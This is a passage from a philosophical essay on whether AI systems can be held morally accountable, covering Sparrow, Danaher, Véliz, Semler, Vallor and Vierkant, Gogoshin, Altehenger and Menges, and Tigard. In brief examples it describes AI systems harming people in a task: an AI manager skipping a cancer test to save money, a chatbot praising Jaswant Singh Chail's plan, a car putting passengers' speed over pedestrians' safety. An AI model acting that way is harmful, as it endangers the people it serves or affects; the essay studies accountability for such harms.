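Suppose the hospital's scan reader belonged to an AIC with $6 million in the bank. The patient could find the AIC in a register, sue it, obtain its records and collect damages. A court would question it, judge it and impose a consequence, which meets most of Bovens's requirements for an accountability relation. The system would have a functional stake in the outcome if it were an agent with long-term plans that required the money, but if it only scored scans, the stake would belong to the owner.

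Suppose the company had only $100,000 and skipped the $50,000 test because the test would save it only $900. After the patient's cancer spread, the company paid out everything it had and closed, leaving nothing more to collect. If a human owner had reasoned this way, the patient would be right to resent him even after he had paid everything he had, because he had considered the risk to other people only as a $900 loss to himself. If the AI manager had done the same calculation, a Delaware court could presume that it knew the risk and intended the foreseeable result. But neither that presumption nor the payment would establish whether the AI manager is someone the patient can resent.

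## Must an agent be able to suffer in order to be held accountable?

Several philosophers would say that the patient can't sensibly resent the AI manager, because no one could make it suffer. The best-known version of this argument is about weapons. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an aircraft flown by an AI system that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this could face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should face trial when there is no pilot.

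The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will eventually make choices that they could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the weapon into battle, much as an officer does by ordering long-range artillery fire. But an artillery shell doesn't choose its target, and Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really does choose, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice. That leaves the machine itself, and his case against blaming it goes roughly like this:

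1. An agent is morally accountable for an act only if it could be appropriate to punish the agent for it.
2. Nothing counts as punishment unless it can make the one punished suffer.
3. The AI systems that armies have, or will have in the foreseeable future, can't suffer.
4. So these systems aren't morally accountable for what they do.

Zac Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

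Sparrow suggests that an army could dock a guilty robot's wages if it earned any, lock it up, give it electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. He thinks these measures might satisfy people's desire for revenge without being punishments. If a grieving relative asked whether the robot had suffered enough, saying that it had been denied oil for its gears or online chess would not answer the question. He also suggests a test. Suppose it turns out that another aircraft dropped the bomb the robot was blamed for. If the robot's treatment was a punishment, people should now feel that they have seriously wronged it and owe it something.

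An AI-run company would probably fail this test. If a court fined one by mistake, the court would refund the money, but few people would think the AI manager had suffered an injustice.

### Does accountability have to include punishment?

People hold one another accountable for many things that nobody would punish. Someone who forgets to pick up a friend from hospital owes her an apology, and the friend may stay angry for a week. Sparrow treats punishment as following from blame. That is natural when the subject is war crimes, but it makes the first premise look more secure than it is.

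He could reply that other people's anger is unpleasant, so blame is itself a mild punishment. This is close to Shoemaker's view that showing anger is a sanction. The premise would then be that an agent is accountable only if blame can hurt it, and AI systems would still seem not to meet that condition. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, suggest that to harm something you must at least give it bad experiences, frustrate a desire, set back an interest or lower its quality of life. They accept that AI systems can have desires, but see no reason to think that blame would generally frustrate those desires.

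Blame probably would not harm an AI agent that wants more computing power, because the agent loses none when a patient shouts at it. A fine might harm the agent if it has a bank account, by taking money it could have spent on computing power. Many people react in roughly the opposite way to small fines, minding the reproach more than the lost money.

A harder case for Sparrow is someone who can't be penalised in any way. Suppose a terminally ill surgeon operates while drunk, kills his patient, and dies that night, before anyone finds out and before he understands what he did. No tribunal can take away his licence, the family can't confront him, and he never feels guilt. The family will still blame him, and it would be odd to tell them they are mistaken because he is dead.

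Sparrow addresses this kind of case in a footnote. He accepts that there are many guilty people whom nobody can in fact punish, but he requires that punishing them would be appropriate and that people can at least imagine doing it. The surgeon meets this condition because he was the kind of being that shame and prison can hurt.

This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the link between accountability and stakes. The surgeon had practically nothing to lose from that operation, only a general capacity to suffer, yet he is accountable for it. So even if the rest of Sparrow's argument is right, it doesn't show that someone who makes a serious decision must have something at stake in it. A judge with a job for life and no interest in anyone's opinion would still meet Sparrow's condition for accountability, because the judge can suffer.

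One could extend the example to a surgeon who has never been able to suffer. But nobody has met such a person, so our intuitions about him are probably weak evidence.

### Does punishment have to hurt?

Sparrow says that he is assuming this, and in another footnote he reviews the main theories of punishment. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it, and he thinks this requires the wrongdoers to suffer. Deterrence also seems to him to require suffering. He leaves open whether punishment meant to educate or rehabilitate offenders does.

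He assumes too quickly that deterrence requires suffering. If the reasoning behind the A-corp is right, a fine can deter an agent that feels nothing. So suffering is essential mainly to the retributive theory.

Even there, the answer depends on how one defines punishment. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), describes retributive punishment as suffering "some harm or setback to interests", and a setback need not be felt. A millionaire who pays a speeding fine without noticing has still been punished, though probably to little effect. Someone could say the same of an AI agent that loses its budget, if it has interests. Altehenger and Menges think it is far from clear what it would mean for an AI system to have them.

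One can also reject retribution, as Altehenger and Menges do. They don't believe that harm to a guilty person is good in itself, so on their view nothing of value is missing if a robot can't suffer for what it did. If they are right, Sparrow loses his best reason for insisting that punishment must hurt, but it doesn't follow that the robot is accountable. Altehenger and Menges separate whether it makes sense to blame AI systems from whether AI systems are blameworthy, and they base their case for blaming them on other things blame does, such as changing behaviour.

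Rejecting retribution does not require rejecting desert altogether. Someone could think the drunk surgeon deserves his patients' anger without thinking it would be good for him to suffer. This is close to Graham's position in the disagreement with Rosen about what resentment involves. If Graham is right, the question about an AI system is whether it can violate a requirement of respect, which may have little to do with whether it can feel pain.

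### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher's argument, like Sparrow's, ends with a harm and nobody to punish for it, but Danaher is mainly describing a mismatch between people's desire for punishment and the lack of anyone who deserves it. When someone gets hurt, people look for a wrongdoer to punish. Danaher expects robots to cause more and more of the harm, and he argues that the robots won't deserve punishment and often the people who made them won't either. People will still want a culprit, and Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He thinks it is much harder to close than a gap in compensation, which insurance or liability without fault can deal with.

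For Danaher, whether someone deserves punishment depends on culpability, which means having intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent about it. The ability to suffer isn't one of his premises. He doubts that robots can have the necessary beliefs and intentions, or that they would be sensitive to moral reasons if they did. A robot that couldn't form an intention therefore wouldn't close the gap even if it felt pain. A robot that knew what it was doing might close it without feeling anything, unless culpability requires consciousness, as some of the philosophers he cites believe.

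Some of his evidence has dated. He pointed to chess computers and face-recognition programs as proof that AI works best when it doesn't imitate human thinking. Language models fit that claim less well, because they learn from human writing and can discuss moral reasons at length, though it is still disputed whether they have beliefs and intentions of the relevant kind. He also observed that after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted individual bankers punished and wasn't satisfied with fines on banks. This shows that people prefer a human culprit when they think there is one, but it is weak evidence about cases where no human is to blame.

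Danaher shares Matthias's view that the makers may lack the control that blame requires. He adds that any remaining blame may be too small to match the harm, even if we add up the shares of everyone on a large team.

A retributivist can object that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this as far as it goes, but he worries about what people will do when their wish to punish someone goes unsatisfied. They may turn on an engineer who did nothing seriously wrong, or lose faith in courts that can't find anyone guilty. They may also punish the robot, like Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a BBC comedy, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher cites experiments in which people held a robot less responsible when it looked less human, and others in which they blamed it less if it explained what it was doing. Neither factor ought to matter,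 but a company that knew about these effects could design a robot to attract the blame that the company deserved.

He also saw an opportunity for people who oppose retribution, because harms without culprits might make the public readier to listen to them. Danaher (2022) is less worried about such gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, where he argues that some of them are welcome. One of his examples is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Whatever she does, she fails someone, and it may be a relief to let a machine decide and to accept that nobody is to blame. This could be right about the last ventilator on a ward, but it doesn't help with the missed cancer, where the system got the answer wrong and there was no terrible choice to make.

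### Knowing what pain is

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, also thinks that an accountable agent must be able to suffer, but her reason has little to do with punishment. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, keep their word, insult people and betray them, just as human beings do, and never feel pleasure, pain or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some of the work they do. Her argument is roughly this:

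1. An agent is morally accountable only if it can understand moral reasons and act on them.
2. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent needs some experience of pain.
3. Algorithms have no experience of pain or of anything else.
4. So algorithms aren't morally accountable.

In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie was responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, and has no idea what aching arms are like. An agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain to respond to such reasons. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because any human being has felt enough pain to begin to understand hers.

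Véliz treats suffering as a source of understanding and motivation, so her argument doesn't require the agent to have anything to lose from the decision. A surgeon who knows what pain is understands what a botched operation does to a patient, and she would understand it just as well even if no tribunal could ever punish her. The man who died before anyone found out is therefore not a counterexample to Véliz's argument. Véliz does say that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because the robot values nothing, but her main argument doesn't depend on this claim.

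Jen Semler (2025) gives the fullest reply in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She imagines a zombie that has harmed someone and knows that it did wrong. It can explain why it acted as it did and why its reasons weren't good enough. It sees that some response is called for and offers to compensate the victim. It lacks only the knowledge of what being hurt feels like, and Semler sees no reason why that should stop anyone from holding it responsible.

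Semler's supporting examples are about how far people can understand things they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. And a person who has only known ordinary sadness shouldn't claim on that basis to understand depression. Semler concludes that when people do understand such things, they don't do so by extrapolating from their own feelings. She borrows a list of what understanding involves from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. It seems an unfeeling agent could do all of these.

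Everyone in Semler's examples is conscious, so the examples show only that you can understand a harm without having had that particular experience, which Véliz already accepts. They don't show that you could understand it without having had any experience at all. People may see what is wrong with hurting an octopus only because they know from their own experience that pain is bad. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she also reasonably asks what a small amount of experience would add, since it is unclear how having once burned your hand helps you understand exile.

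Véliz's best argument that suffering matters is that being able to suffer helps an agent care about others. Anyone who has suffered at all can dread extreme poverty, and so can be moved by someone else's poverty, whereas for a system that feels nothing, "values" are items on a list with numbers attached. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent could still want other people to be well off and act on that desire. The disagreement is now roughly over whether a desire that nobody feels amounts to caring, and it isn't obvious what would settle it.

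Semler concedes that her argument won't persuade people, such as Strawson and Shoemaker, whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central place. This is a significant concession, because moral accountability is usually explained through resentment and guilt. Still, it is the patient who feels the resentment, in response to the quality of the other party's will. Someone who thinks good will means giving other people's interests their proper weight could find good will, or a lack of it, in a zombie.

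Véliz also has the practical worry that if people start to treat algorithms as moral agents, those who designed, bought or were supposed to supervise them will escape the blame they deserve. That danger is real, and robots built to attract blame, which Danaher discusses, would make it worse. But it is a reason to be careful about what we say in public, and it doesn't affect whether an algorithm could be accountable. Besides, two parties can be to blame for the same harm.

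### Babies, dogs and child soldiers

Being able to suffer isn't enough to make an agent accountable. A baby can feel pain, but nobody holds it accountable for what it does. A dog that bites a postman can suffer and can learn not to do it again, but demanding an apology from it would be pointless. Semler's explanation is that toddlers can act but don't have moral concepts, such as wrongness. Altehenger and Menges, however, leave open whether toddlers and many animals can be blameworthy.

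Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers. They can suffer, and they make real choices, so the commander who sends them into battle doesn't fully control what they do. He thinks it would still be wrong to punish them, because they don't understand the full moral meaning of their acts and so can't connect the punishment with the crime. He thinks that for the foreseeable future autonomous weapons will similarly be independent enough to make blaming the commander unfair, but nowhere near accountable themselves.

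Psychopaths are a harder case. Véliz counts them as evidence that intelligence isn't sufficient for moral agency, since they can discuss moral arguments without feeling guilt or sympathy. They do feel pain, though perhaps less than other people, and she suggests that moral agency may require moral emotions as well as sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. Semler thinks psychopaths may just be bad moral agents, or that their problem may be poor self-control.

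Children, at least, become accountable mostly as their understanding grows. A four-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can both be miserable, but only the fourteen-year-old can properly answer for setting fire to a shed. This gives some support to Semler, though we would expect the same pattern if accountability required both feeling and understanding and every child could feel from birth.

### If an AI system could suffer

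Véliz says she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, but that anyone who claims they can feel has to supply the evidence. She suspects sentience may need a body like ours. Even if some future system could suffer, that alone wouldn't make it accountable. If it could suffer but understood no more than a toddler does, punishing it would just be cruel.

If a machine that could suffer also understood what it had done, and had intended it or been reckless about it, the arguments from Sparrow, Danaher and Véliz would no longer count against blaming it. But Sparrow points out that a machine people could properly punish would be one they could also wrong. An army of such robots would defeat its purpose of fighting without risking soldiers' lives, because the robots would be soldiers and their destruction would be as serious as a human death.

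The same goes for a hospital, where nobody should want to give an AI that reads scans the capacity to suffer so that there is someone to blame when it misses a tumour. If it could suffer, it would also matter a great deal to punish the right copy. If the system ran as a thousand copies and only one had been reckless, punishing the others might mean hurting 999 innocents. Arbel and colleagues' problem of counting AI systems would then be a problem of justice as well as deterrence.

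### The rule for weapons

In 2019 the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles aren't legally binding. In 2023 the same countries asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, by consensus, and to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. They left open whether an agreement would be binding, and the talks had not produced one by the start of 2026.

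The principle doesn't include a reason why accountability can't be transferred, so a government can accept it without taking a view on suffering. Sparrow also thinks a machine can't be held accountable, but he denies the principle's assumption that there will always be a human who can fairly be held responsible. He expected military pressure to remove humans from the decision, because battles are getting too fast for them and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. He thinks using the weapon would then be unethical, because it would be unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame.

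Danaher mentions a precedent for the unfairness to officers. An American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know what the troops were doing. The verdict has been controversial ever since. A government could comply with the 2019 principle by using only weapons that its officers do control. It could also comply by letting the weapons choose their own targets and naming an officer to answer for whatever they do, but that would produce more cases like Yamashita's.

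## Must an accountable agent be changed by what its decisions lead to?

Some philosophers think the main reason to make people answer for bad decisions is to improve their future conduct. On this view, people blame one another and demand explanations and apologies because, over time, this makes them better at seeing what they owe to others. The military commission that sentenced Yamashita to death did not have this aim, but most people who have to answer for a bad decision are back at work soon afterwards. If the view is right, an accountable agent needs a formative stake, meaning that the people it harms must be able to change it.

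An argument like this doesn't need a theory of punishment. It also explains why nobody holds babies accountable: they can't yet learn from being told they have let somebody down.

### Building better agents

Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer are two of the main defenders of this view. They follow Strawson in starting from how people actually hold each other responsible. Philosophers used to start by asking what a responsible agent must have, such as free will or self-control, and then check who has it. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) compare being a responsible agent to being a competent mountain biker, who gets worse without riding, rather than to being lactose intolerant, which doesn't depend on what a person does.

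McGeer adds that nobody can maintain this skill alone. Shared norms keep changing, and we follow the changes by noticing how others react to us. A man who has told the same joke at work for thirty years may not learn that it is no longer acceptable until a colleague doesn't laugh.

On this view, blame for a past act is justified mostly by its future effects. Philosophers call such a practice proleptic, meaning that it treats people as responsible agents partly to make them into responsible agents. Parents do this when they tell a four-year-old that they expected better of her. Vargas calls the aim "building better beings" and thinks adults need the practice too.

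Schlick wanted blame to improve behaviour, while Vargas and McGeer want it to make people better able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The two views are easy to confuse when applied to human beings, because people's behaviour and this ability usually improve together, but in a machine one may improve without the other.

### What people have that machines lack

Matthias blamed the responsibility gap on a lack of knowledge and control. Vallor and Vierkant call these a "red herring", since human beings have less of both than they like to think. In one experiment they mention, seeing national flags without noticing them led people to vote for more central parties. In another, disgusting faces lowered people's moral ratings of certain decisions. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such results replicate and how much they matter outside the laboratory. But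 their point doesn't depend on these experiments, because people often can't say why they did something and make up a reason when asked.

Vallor and Vierkant conclude that responsibility never rested on knowledge and control alone, whereas some philosophers conclude that human beings aren't responsible for anything. Vallor and Vierkant's view is reasonable, but they pass quickly over differences in how much knowledge and control people have. For example, a radiologist who can't explain why she missed a tumour could still have looked at the scan again.

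Vallor and Vierkant think the practice keeps going among such imperfect agents because people are vulnerable to one another. A doctor's mistakes can hurt her patient, and she can face his anger, her own shame, or the loss of her reputation or job. Because each can hurt the other, each has a reason to listen. The patient also ought to treat the doctor with some respect and hear her out before judging her. Vallor and Vierkant think the practice protects the doctor too, because someone whom nobody corrects may keep misusing her power until others shut her out.

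A machine feels nothing when a patient is angry with it. The people who build and run the machine could be affected by that anger, but they usually work where they don't encounter it. This leaves a vulnerability gap, in which nobody behind the decision is both vulnerable to the patient's response and in the right position to receive it.

### Three wrong diagnoses

They test the idea on three versions of one medical error, which leaves a patient permanently disabled.

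In the first version, a clinician examines the patient's symptoms and lab results and diagnoses the wrong disease. Even afterwards she doesn't know why. She could invent an explanation, but the results just looked to her like that disease. Still, she and the patient both know that she has to answer for the mistake, even if she turns out to have a good excuse. Seeing that the patient feels betrayed may also lead her to check her guesses with a colleague more often.

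In the second version, the patient uploads his results and an automated system returns the diagnosis. A medical professional, who works on a team with software engineers and data scientists, occasionally checks a sample of the system's output. No one on the team has met the patient. He doesn't know who must answer to him, and the medical professional may not think it is her. It isn't obvious why it should be her rather than the person who built the model.

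In the third version, the medical professional invented and built the same kind of system and is its only user. He may understand the wrong diagnosis no better than the team did, but he is obviously the one who has to face the patient.

Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the gap in the second version comes from the number of people involved and their distance from the patient. Comparing the first two versions suggests that the lack of an explanation doesn't create the gap, since the clinician has none either and still has to answer. Comparing the second with the third suggests that the AI system doesn't create it by itself.

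However, the inventor in the third version may differ from the professional in the second in more than vulnerability. The inventor couldn't control that particular diagnosis, but he decided how to build the system, how much to test it and whether to use it on patients. The professional may have decided none of these things. Several of Matthias's critics say that whoever chooses to use an unpredictable machine is responsible for what it does. They can explain, without mentioning vulnerability, why the inventor has to answer for the diagnosis.

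Suppose the inventor sells his diagnoses through an anonymous app and never reads the complaints. He is then as hidden from the patient as anyone on the team. Most people would say he still has to answer for his diagnoses and is avoiding it. So actual exposure can't be what makes him answerable. Something else must make him answerable, and that is why he ought to be exposed.

Vallor and Vierkant suggest that the answerable party is the one the patient trusted, openly or by implication, to be careful with him. That includes the hidden inventor, because anyone who uses the app relies on whoever is behind it. It may also include the company in the second version, since the patient who uploaded his results presumably trusted the company that offered the service, even if he couldn't have named anyone who worked there. If so, the company owes him an answer, but he lacks a person who can give it.

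### A future that can get worse

Deb Roy, director of the Center for Constructive Communication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes a related argument about speech in his Atlantic essay *Words Without Consequence* (2026). People who say harmful things risk disapproval, legal penalties and a damaged reputation. In a passage that MIT News quotes, Roy writes that these forces "presuppose a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by its words. He finds no such agent in a large language model. The chatbot that told Jaswant Singh Chail his plan was very wise, for example, could not lose friends over what it said when the plan became known.

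Roy's condition has two parts, and Vallor and Vierkant need the first as much as he does. Nobody can learn from a mistake without still being there when someone points it out. (How far an AI system is still there depends on facts about its training and memory.)

The second part is about loss, which an agent can suffer without being changed. The law might be able to expose an AI to loss. If an AI-run company had its own bank account, a court could make its future worse, at least financially. It is much less clear that anyone could give such a company the openness to other people that Vallor and Vierkant have in mind.

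Roy doesn't propose to build such an agent. He has since argued in another essay, *Who stands behind the words?*, that some person should be answerable for every text in public life, whether or not an AI system helped to write it. He discusses the essay with Dizikes (2026) in *Q&A*. One problem is in public consultation, where officials have long had to weed out mass-produced comments on policies. AI systems can now produce comments that each look as if a real citizen stands behind them. Roy's centre uses AI to find themes in recorded discussions, but lets the participants check and override the results at each key step.

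### The argument step by step

Put more bluntly than Vallor and Vierkant put it, the argument from formative stakes goes like this:

1. It makes sense to hold an agent morally accountable only if doing so tends to make it better at recognising moral reasons and acting on them.
2. Doing so can have that effect only on an agent that other people's responses can move.
3. Other people's responses can't move a machine, and they seldom reach the people who build and run it.
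4. So when an AI system makes a decision, there is often nobody whom it makes sense to hold morally accountable.

Whether the third step is true depends on what "move" means. Suppose the hospital collects every patient complaint about its scan reader, and engineers use them to retrain it so that it misses fewer tumours. The complaints have changed the system, and if that counts as moving it, the third step is false.

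Vallor and Vierkant mean more than a change in behaviour. A radiologist who understands why a patient is angry treats what the patient tells her as a reason. She will look harder at the next scan, but she may also start to ring patients sooner when a result worries her, or speak to a colleague who takes the same shortcut. If a complaint is unfair, she can explain why and carry on as before. The retrained system may only have become more likely to flag marks of a certain shape, and any moral understanding behind that change belonged to the engineers.

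Since people can modify many systems through complaints, the argument needs a different claim, that complaints can't give the system reasons. That may well be true, but Véliz and Semler disagree about whether something that feels nothing can understand why an act is wrong. Anyone who sides with Semler will ask why a future system couldn't take a complaint as a reason.

The difference is also harder to draw in people than it seems. Vallor and Vierkant write that the patient's reaction may sharpen the clinician's judgment "whether or not they are conscious of the mechanism". They have to allow for this because they argue that people often don't know why they act as they do. But a clinician whose habits shift without her noticing seems to have been modified, at least on that occasion. They could reply that she is still an agent who already understands what patients need from her, and that the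 unnoticed change serves that understanding. That is plausible, but it would mean that much of what distinguishes her from the machine was there before the patient reacted.

### Good behaviour and good reasons

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that blame does little more than modify behavior, in people as well as machines. She considers an agent morally responsible if it can reliably follow its society's moral norms. A robot that could do this would therefore be morally responsible, whatever went on inside it.

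In Gogoshin's main example, a man promises to help a friend move house, then stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. Breaking the promise would have been just as wrong if the friend had never found out, so the resentment isn't what made it wrong. But the resentment stings, and the man may keep his next promise only to avoid being resented again. His friend can't see which reason he acted on. People also tend not to ask about motives when someone does the right thing, so they often praise a person who was only trying to impress bystanders. She even thinks that blame can get in the way of moral understanding, because a person who is afraid of embarrassment may think about that instead of about the friend who needs help.

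She concludes that people's responses to one another directly train only behaviour. Human beings have to feel hurt by those responses for the training to work, but a machine doesn't, because its designers can get the behaviour in other ways.

Vallor and Vierkant reply that holding people responsible is supposed to develop moral agents as well as improve their behaviour. Borrowing a point from Per-Erik Milam, they argue that if we could one day steer an asteroid away from the Earth, that wouldn't make the asteroid responsible for where it goes. They think a well-behaved machine could still be very useful, because it could support the moral life of the people around it.

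The asteroid comparison is a little unfair to Gogoshin, because her robots, unlike an asteroid, can follow moral norms. She is right that nobody can inspect a motive directly, but people do have evidence about motives. The friend could learn a lot from what the man does when he is sure that nobody will find out, or when the situation is new to him and keeping his word takes some thought. Gogoshin could include such situations in her test, since what he does in them is still behaviour. But the more of them she includes, the harder it is to imagine an agent that passes reliably without understanding what promises are for.

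Her view also has an awkward result for people. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible, even though everyone treats them as having it. On this view, a radiologist who never opens the files might not be responsible for the reports they sign, although one who failed to open a file just once would be responsible for that report.

Gogoshin separates being responsible from being a sensible target of blame. She accepts that blaming a robot could create a "blame vacuum", because the robot can't feel guilty and the victim can't really forgive it. This is close to the gap that worries Vallor and Vierkant. But she points out that victims already get no satisfaction from many human wrongdoers, such as some people with addictions or severe mental disorders. She proposes that social institutions help such wrongdoers make amends, or make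 amends on their behalf, and give their victims somewhere to go for help. The same institutions could do this for robots. However, if moral accountability means being a fitting target of blame, a robot that followed the rules would be responsible in Gogoshin's sense but have little moral accountability.

### What blame does for everyone else

Vallor and Vierkant assume that blame works through its effect on the person blamed. Altehenger and Menges examine the useful effects that philosophers attribute to blame and ask how many still occur when the target is an AI system.

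| What blame can do | What it needs from the target | Can it work with an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the guilty what they deserve | Something that blame can harm | Probably not, and they doubt that this is valuable |
| Change future behaviour | A way of learning from blame | Yes, if engineers build one |
| Start a conversation about what was wrong | An ability to explain itself, unless others do the talking | Partly |
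| Protest | Nothing | Yes |
| Signal the blamer's values | Nothing | Yes |
| Adjust a relationship | An ability to decide and to keep to standards | Yes |

They describe two ways blame could change a system's behaviour. The system could log people's blame and pass it to a human supervisor, who decides whether to reprogram it, or it could learn from the blame by itself. They think blame might sometimes work better on a system than on people. A person who sincerely accepts a criticism may still give in to temptation the next day, and many people respond to blame by looking for someone else's fault, but a well-designed system needn't do either.

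Their more surprising argument is that blame can be useful even when it never reaches its target. People still discuss what American slaveholders and German Nazis did, and can learn from the discussion even though most of those they condemn are long dead and can't explain themselves or improve. Similarly, if a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety, the pedestrians can protest. By doing so, they make it clear to themselves and anyone listening that their safety counts, whether or not the car can understand them. People who blame the car also show bystanders what they stand for, and can show solidarity with somebody it has injured.

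Altehenger and Menges take this last idea, that blame works as a signal, from a paper by David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas. So Vargas, one of the philosophers who think blame builds better agents, also thinks that some blame leaves out the blamed person, as when people gossip. The two views are compatible, since blame can do several things. But the second makes the first step of the argument from formative stakes look too strong, because blaming an agent can make sense even if it does nothing for that agent.

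The last row of the table is the least convincing. Altehenger and Menges adapt an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, in which a butler must take great care over the staff plan. If he got careless, his employer might give the job to someone else, which would be a quiet form of blame. Suppose an AI system replaces the butler and starts to neglect the staff plan because it is searching the internet for bargains. Its users stop relying on it and order a new one. The two responses are very similar, as Altehenger and Menges think, but the users' response is also very similar to returning a faulty kettle. The employer's decision probably seems like blame because the butler could mind it, or at least see that he had earned it.

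Altehenger and Menges also need to explain how it could be acceptable to blame something that isn't blameworthy. Blaming a person who isn't blameworthy is usually unfair because blame hurts. If blame can't hurt an AI system, that objection doesn't apply. Vallor and Vierkant find this invulnerability worrying, but for Altehenger and Menges it is one reason why blaming machines may be harmless.

Blaming the car may harm some people, because the real culprit could get away while others are shouting at the car. Altehenger and Menges accept this and claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, which other considerations can outweigh. They add that sometimes there is no human culprit to let off, and that sometimes the victim needs support before anyone can find the culprit.

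Vallor and Vierkant don't discuss this argument by name, but part of their conclusion bears on it. They think an exchange between two people who can hurt each other is valuable even if another method would get everyone to follow the rules equally well, because people come to understand themselves partly by having to answer to others, and trust and solidarity grow in the same way. Protest and signalling provide some of these benefits among the people who join in. But a pedestrian who protests against a car gets no reply from it, and the car can't come to understand what it did. Whether that is a serious loss depends on how often people have such exchanges now. Altehenger and Menges cite Shoemaker and Vargas's observation that most blame happens behind the wrongdoer's back.

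### Demanding better next time

Daniel Tigard thinks there is no responsibility gap to worry about. As Danaher summarises his argument, if we can trace a machine's act to a human being, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, nobody is responsible, so it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame.

That argument could seem cold to someone injured by an automated system, but Tigard also makes a more constructive proposal. People already hold others to account in many ways, depending on what they are dealing with. An owner may have to answer for an unpredictable dog, for example. People also demand that others do better in future, often without wanting them to suffer, and Tigard thinks we can make this demand of AI systems. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he aims to find general mechanisms for holding many different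 things responsible, and grants that these will fall short of the full responsibility we ascribe to people. He notes that we fine corporations even though they are unlikely to respond as a guilty person would. He also expects sanctions to work less well on an AI system that is more intelligent than we are.

Vallor and Vierkant agree with much of this. They too want new ways of making the people behind AI systems answer for those systems, and they accept that machines could provide some of the explanations. They first object that Tigard doesn't explain what justifies these different practices. They think Vargas and McGeer supply the justification, on the condition that a new practice produces more responsible agents over time. Telling a machine to do better could meet that condition only through its effect on people.

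Tigard wants AI systems to give people the explanations they need to understand what happened to them. Vallor and Vierkant also object that this leaves out the emotional side of answering, in which the injured person's anger gets through to someone. The patient with the missed cancer might receive an excellent technical account of why the system cleared his scan and still feel that nobody had answered him. They think people can owe other kinds of answers too. If a friend lends you her car and another driver scrapes it while it is safely parked, you have done nothing wrong, but you still owe her an account of what you saw and some help with the police report.

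This makes Vallor and Vierkant unusual among writers on responsibility gaps. Oimann and Tollon sort these writers by whether they think that being responsible comes first, as a fact about an agent's capacities, or that our practices of holding one another responsible settle who is responsible. They looked at seven authors and found none who took the second view and also believed in a gap. That makes sense, because if our practices settle who is responsible, we can apparently close any gap by changing them. Vallor and Vierkant come close to combining the two. They think the practices come first but can stop working when the people who are supposed to take part in them never meet.

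### People who can't reform

If accountability requires being changed by what one's decisions lead to, people who don't change may not be accountable. Vallor and Vierkant write that holding people responsible stays justified as long as they aren't "helpless to improve". Altehenger and Menges mention people with narcissistic personality disorder, who may find it very hard or even impossible to take a constructive part in a conversation about what they did wrong. A surgeon like this could dismiss every complaint about his work, and requiring change for accountability would seem to excuse him for the next operation he botched.

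One could answer that the surgeon isn't accountable, and that the hospital should manage him as Strawson thought people manage those they exempt. This is believable if he can't understand the complaints, but much less so if he is an ordinary arrogant surgeon who understands them and doesn't care. People usually blame someone like that more, and would be surprised to hear that his stubbornness excused him.

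The drunk surgeon who died on the night he killed his patient is an even harder case, because he is already dead when people blame him, so blame cannot improve him. A defender of formative stakes might reply that we should judge the practice of blame as a whole, since blaming surgeons who drink before operating makes surgeons in general more careful, even if it comes too late for this one. But then the learning is done by people other than the one blamed, and they could also learn from blaming a machine. The reply would therefore concede most of what Altehenger and Menges want.

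A better reply is that the surgeon was the right kind of agent. For decades other people's responses could change how he worked, and it is an accident that they couldn't this time. No machine of the kind Vallor and Vierkant describe was ever open to such responses. By this standard, the surgeon is accountable and the machine is not. The arrogant surgeon is accountable too, provided that he could have listened.

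But it changes the claim, much as Sparrow's footnote changed his. The claim now requires only that other people can affect an accountable agent in that way, not that the agent is changed by what this decision leads to. A radiologist who retires the day after she misses the tumour meets this condition as well as one who works for another twenty years.

Whether answering to an injured person makes professionals better is also an empirical question. Vallor and Vierkant's example of such improvement is the clinician who starts to consult her colleagues, and they add that the reactions she meets must not be exaggerated or misdirected. In practice they often are, and a frightened doctor may learn to order unnecessary tests or to avoid difficult patients.

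### The people behind the machine

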